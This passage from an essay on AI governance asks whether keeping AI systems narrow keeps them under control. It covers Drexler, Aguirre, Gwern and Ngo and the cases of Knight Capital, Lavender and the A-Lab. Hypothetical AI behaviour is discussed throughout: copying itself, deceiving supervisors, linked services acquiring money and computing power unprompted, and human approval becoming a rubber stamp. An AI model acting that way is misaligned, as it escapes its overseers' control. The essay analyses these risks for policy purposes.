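The third and best reason to expect narrow systems to stay under control is their ignorance. A program that has learned only from share prices has no information about passwords, computer networks or people's weaknesses, so it can't work out how to copy itself or deceive its supervisor. But this reason doesn't apply to all of Drexler's services, because he would let a translation system know a great deal about the world if that improved its translations. He relies on training to keep such a system on its task.

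### Which risks remain

Aguirre's three properties leave out efficacy, the part of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four-part profile that measures how much a system can change its environment. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay, Aguirre lists an auction bidding bot among the least problematic systems because it is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. That description fits both a bot that bids for antiques and one with a billion dollars to spend, though the second could change its environment far more.

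| Risk | Effect of keeping the system narrow |
|---|---|
| Seeking power outside its domain | Removes most of it |
| Acting faster than people can respond | None |
| Repeating one mistake on a large scale | None |
| Pursuing a wrong objective | Confines the damage to one domain |
| Interacting badly with other systems | Little, since simple programs can set one another off |
| Harmful use by the owner | Little, though each tool serves fewer purposes |

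Testing AI systems one at a time cannot easily rule out harmful interactions between them. The *Singapore Consensus* points out that a self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among people may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, because those cars behave differently from people.

Misuse by the owner may even become easier. Aguirre observes that a rich criminal could already hire chemists to design a weapon, but would struggle to persuade them to do something so plainly wrong. Skilled, obedient software removes that obstacle. He therefore wants strict limits on which powerful tools developers release to the public.

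The AI researcher Richard Ngo has described ways AI could cause harm even without autonomous general agents. A small elite could hold power longer if AI did the work of keeping control, because the elite would need fewer people to cooperate. Narrow AI may also be well suited to manipulation, because developers can collect plenty of data on how people respond, the task is fairly self-contained, and human psychology changes slowly. He adds that AI could make war between great powers more likely, and that people might one day exploit digital minds capable of suffering.

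Ngo calls this analysis very speculative, and he expects ordinary safeguards to deal with some of the dangers, such as a single fault in the software that runs a power grid. The 2010 flash crash is a reason for caution about relying on safeguards, since regulators strengthened the trading halts only after the existing ones proved inadequate. His larger concerns don't depend on a machine escaping control. For example, a surveillance program could do exactly what a dictator wants, and making it narrower would not help the people being monitored.

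### Do tools turn into agents?

In *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, the policy researcher Helen Toner lists several open questions, including whether future AI will still basically be a tool. The best-known argument that it won't is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. He argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools and will outcompete them commercially.

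The commercial argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far speeding up one step can speed up a whole process. Suppose software takes eight minutes to analyse a decision and a person takes two minutes to approve it. If *h* is the person's share of the original time and the software becomes *s* times as fast,

overall speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

With *h* at 0.2 and software ten times as fast, the whole process takes 2.8 minutes instead of ten, about 3.6 times as fast. However fast the software gets, the process can never become more than five times as fast. Removing the person would have saved 20 per cent of the time with the original software, but would save 71 per cent with the faster software. The temptation to drop human approval therefore grows as the software gets faster, even if the person is as useful as before.

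Gwern's second argument is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to collect, while a tool works with the data it receives. Self-driving laboratories support this point, since they choose each experiment based on earlier ones. An agent can also refrain from acting, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool.

Yet those laboratories became autonomous without becoming general. They choose which data to collect, within limits that chemists have set. Gwern's essay is therefore a stronger objection to Karnofsky, who wanted software that doesn't act, than to Aguirre, who accepts autonomous systems if they are narrow. The pressure towards generality comes instead from the low cost of giving an existing general model another task.

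Other critics doubt that developers can keep a capable system passive. *Tools want to become agents* reasons that a tool asked for the best plan will often recommend using the tool as an agent, because it is its owner's most effective resource. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whatever its engineers intended. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) expects selection to favour systems that pursue outcomes over those that follow single instructions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that a system could in theory be highly capable without being an agent, but expects the systems with the most impact to be autonomous agents.

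Drexler had already replied to part of this. He grants that speed is decisive in high-frequency trading and missile defence, but he thinks quality matters more in strategy. A system that could make excellent decisions could also offer a leader several excellent options, and choosing among them can be quick. Handing over higher-level decisions would bring more risk and less benefit, so he expects senior people to keep their authority.

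The evidence so far is mixed. By early 2026, public tools that let AI agents make changes had become more widely used than those that only read or analyse data, as Gwern would predict. But trading firms still mainly limited autonomous AI to lower-risk work, despite intense competition. They may be delaying riskier uses rather than ruling them out.

### Control through deployment

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI's abilities may keep growing, but argue that people can stop those abilities from turning into power, meaning how far a system can modify its environment. They think having a person approve every action is a poor way to do this, because the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less careful competitor wins. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs,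 reversible actions and "least privilege", a rule from computer security that gives a system only the access its task needs.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to want control over their AI, since unreliable products lose money. Of the four self-driving companies they compare, Waymo had the best safety record and was also the most successful. Uber, whose self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, sold the unit. Four companies are a small sample, and the incentive works only if the company pays for its mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, which matters because an army doesn't lose sales when a targeting error kills people.

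They think a general model can be safe in a well-designed role. Relins and Birks disagree, arguing that a system built on a general model counts as general however narrowly it is packaged. Each side is right about a different risk. If a language model can order at most 1,000 shares an hour, that limit holds whatever the model knows, so the possible loss depends on the deployment. But the frequency of foolish trades depends on the model, and narrow packaging does little to make it measurable.

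### Is a collection of narrow services still narrow?

Drexler says that the "C" in comprehensive AI services is effectively equivalent to the "G" in artificial general intelligence. His services would together cover every task, including coordinating one another and developing new services, so the whole is general by design. Aguirre also allows composite systems that are highly general and capable, as long as no component comes close to that on its own and people keep strict control.

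Suppose a hypothetical company uses three narrow AI services, one to forecast prices, one to trade and one to rent computers. They remain three separate tools while a manager passes results from one to the next. If a fourth program takes over that job, with instructions to maximise profit, the combined system can earn money and spend it on more computing power, which none of the parts could do alone.

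Testing each service separately would not be enough, because services can interact. Ten services can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, not counting larger groups. Drexler proposes that independent systems check one another's work and that developers keep the connections between services open to inspection. But he acknowledges that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, that linked services might come to act like an agent, and that someone could use them to build a dangerous one. His proposal is better understood as an argument for building systems from visible, separately testable parts than as an argument for keeping AI narrow.

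### Knight Capital, Lavender and the A-Lab

The program that nearly bankrupted Knight Capital in 2012 was autonomous, extremely narrow and not intelligent at all. Aguirre's scheme would place it beside the bidding bot, despite the damage it did. Its narrowness kept that damage within the stock market. The program traded too fast for Karnofsky's remedy, which is to show each trade to a person. Gwern cites Knight as a firm that could not keep many people in the loop, but this explains only part of the failure. Knight also lacked an automatic comparison of outgoing orders with incoming ones, the kind of independent check that Drexler recommends.

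Lavender, the Israeli military's targeting system, comes close to Karnofsky's idea of a tool, since it scored people and left the decision to an officer. Such a tool should present its reasoning for a person to consider, but no design can make an army consider it. Officers described approvals that took seconds, though the Israeli military disputes their account. Gwern had warned that workload was turning the people who oversee American drones into rubber stamps. Drexler's prediction that senior people would keep the strategic decisions also appears to have held. According to the officers, people made the choices that caused much of the harm, such as where to set the score threshold.

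The proposal to keep AI narrow is strongest for the A-Lab, a laboratory whose best-known failure was a set of overstated discoveries. However, the A-Lab was safe mainly because it used small samples and excluded some hazardous elements, and both precautions would also work with a general model in charge. A laboratory that uses only narrow software also loses the flexibility of the Toronto laboratory, where general-model agents developed missing procedures, unless it pays people to do that work.

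### What would settle the dispute

A direct test would give a narrow program and a general model the same task, permitted actions and budget, then compare their errors and the harm each caused. If the general model did as well under unfamiliar conditions and deliberate attack, the case for narrowness in that field would be weaker. Relins and Birks, who propose a pause on general models in policing, would end it once researchers had methods and findings good enough to describe how the models behave in particular police tasks.

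Aguirre sets a stricter standard for autonomous tools. He says a guarantee of safety should include a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. A firm relying on a trading program's record would need about 3,000 days without a serious failure, or 12 years of trading, to be 95 per cent sure that the program fails seriously on fewer than one day in 1,000. The program and the market would also have to stay unchanged throughout. Mathematical proof that a program has some property, such as a working off switch, would be quicker. In 2025 Aguirre wrote that such proofs were possible for quite short programs and simple properties, which favours narrow systems, though he expected AI to make them possible for more complex programs and properties.

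Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If it did either, their confidence that people working with AI can stay in control would be harder to defend. Drexler's confidence in a leader choosing from a menu of options would also be harder to defend if AI were that persuasive, because it could steer the leader's choice.

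Testing Gwern's claim that tools give way to agents requires records of where firms and armies remove human approval, and why. The claim would gain support if they removed it from slow decisions, such as whether to attack a building that has stood for years. Removing it from high-frequency trading would prove little, since Drexler expects that too. For composite systems, the most telling evidence would be a group of separately tested narrow services that began to acquire money, access or computing power without being told to.

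The benefits are also disputed. In 2025 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit, published a scenario of a future built on controllable AI with limited agency. A scenario can show that such a future is coherent, but not that it would produce as many cures as one with general AI. Aguirre accepts that some cures would take longer to arrive without general AI, and considers this a real drawback.
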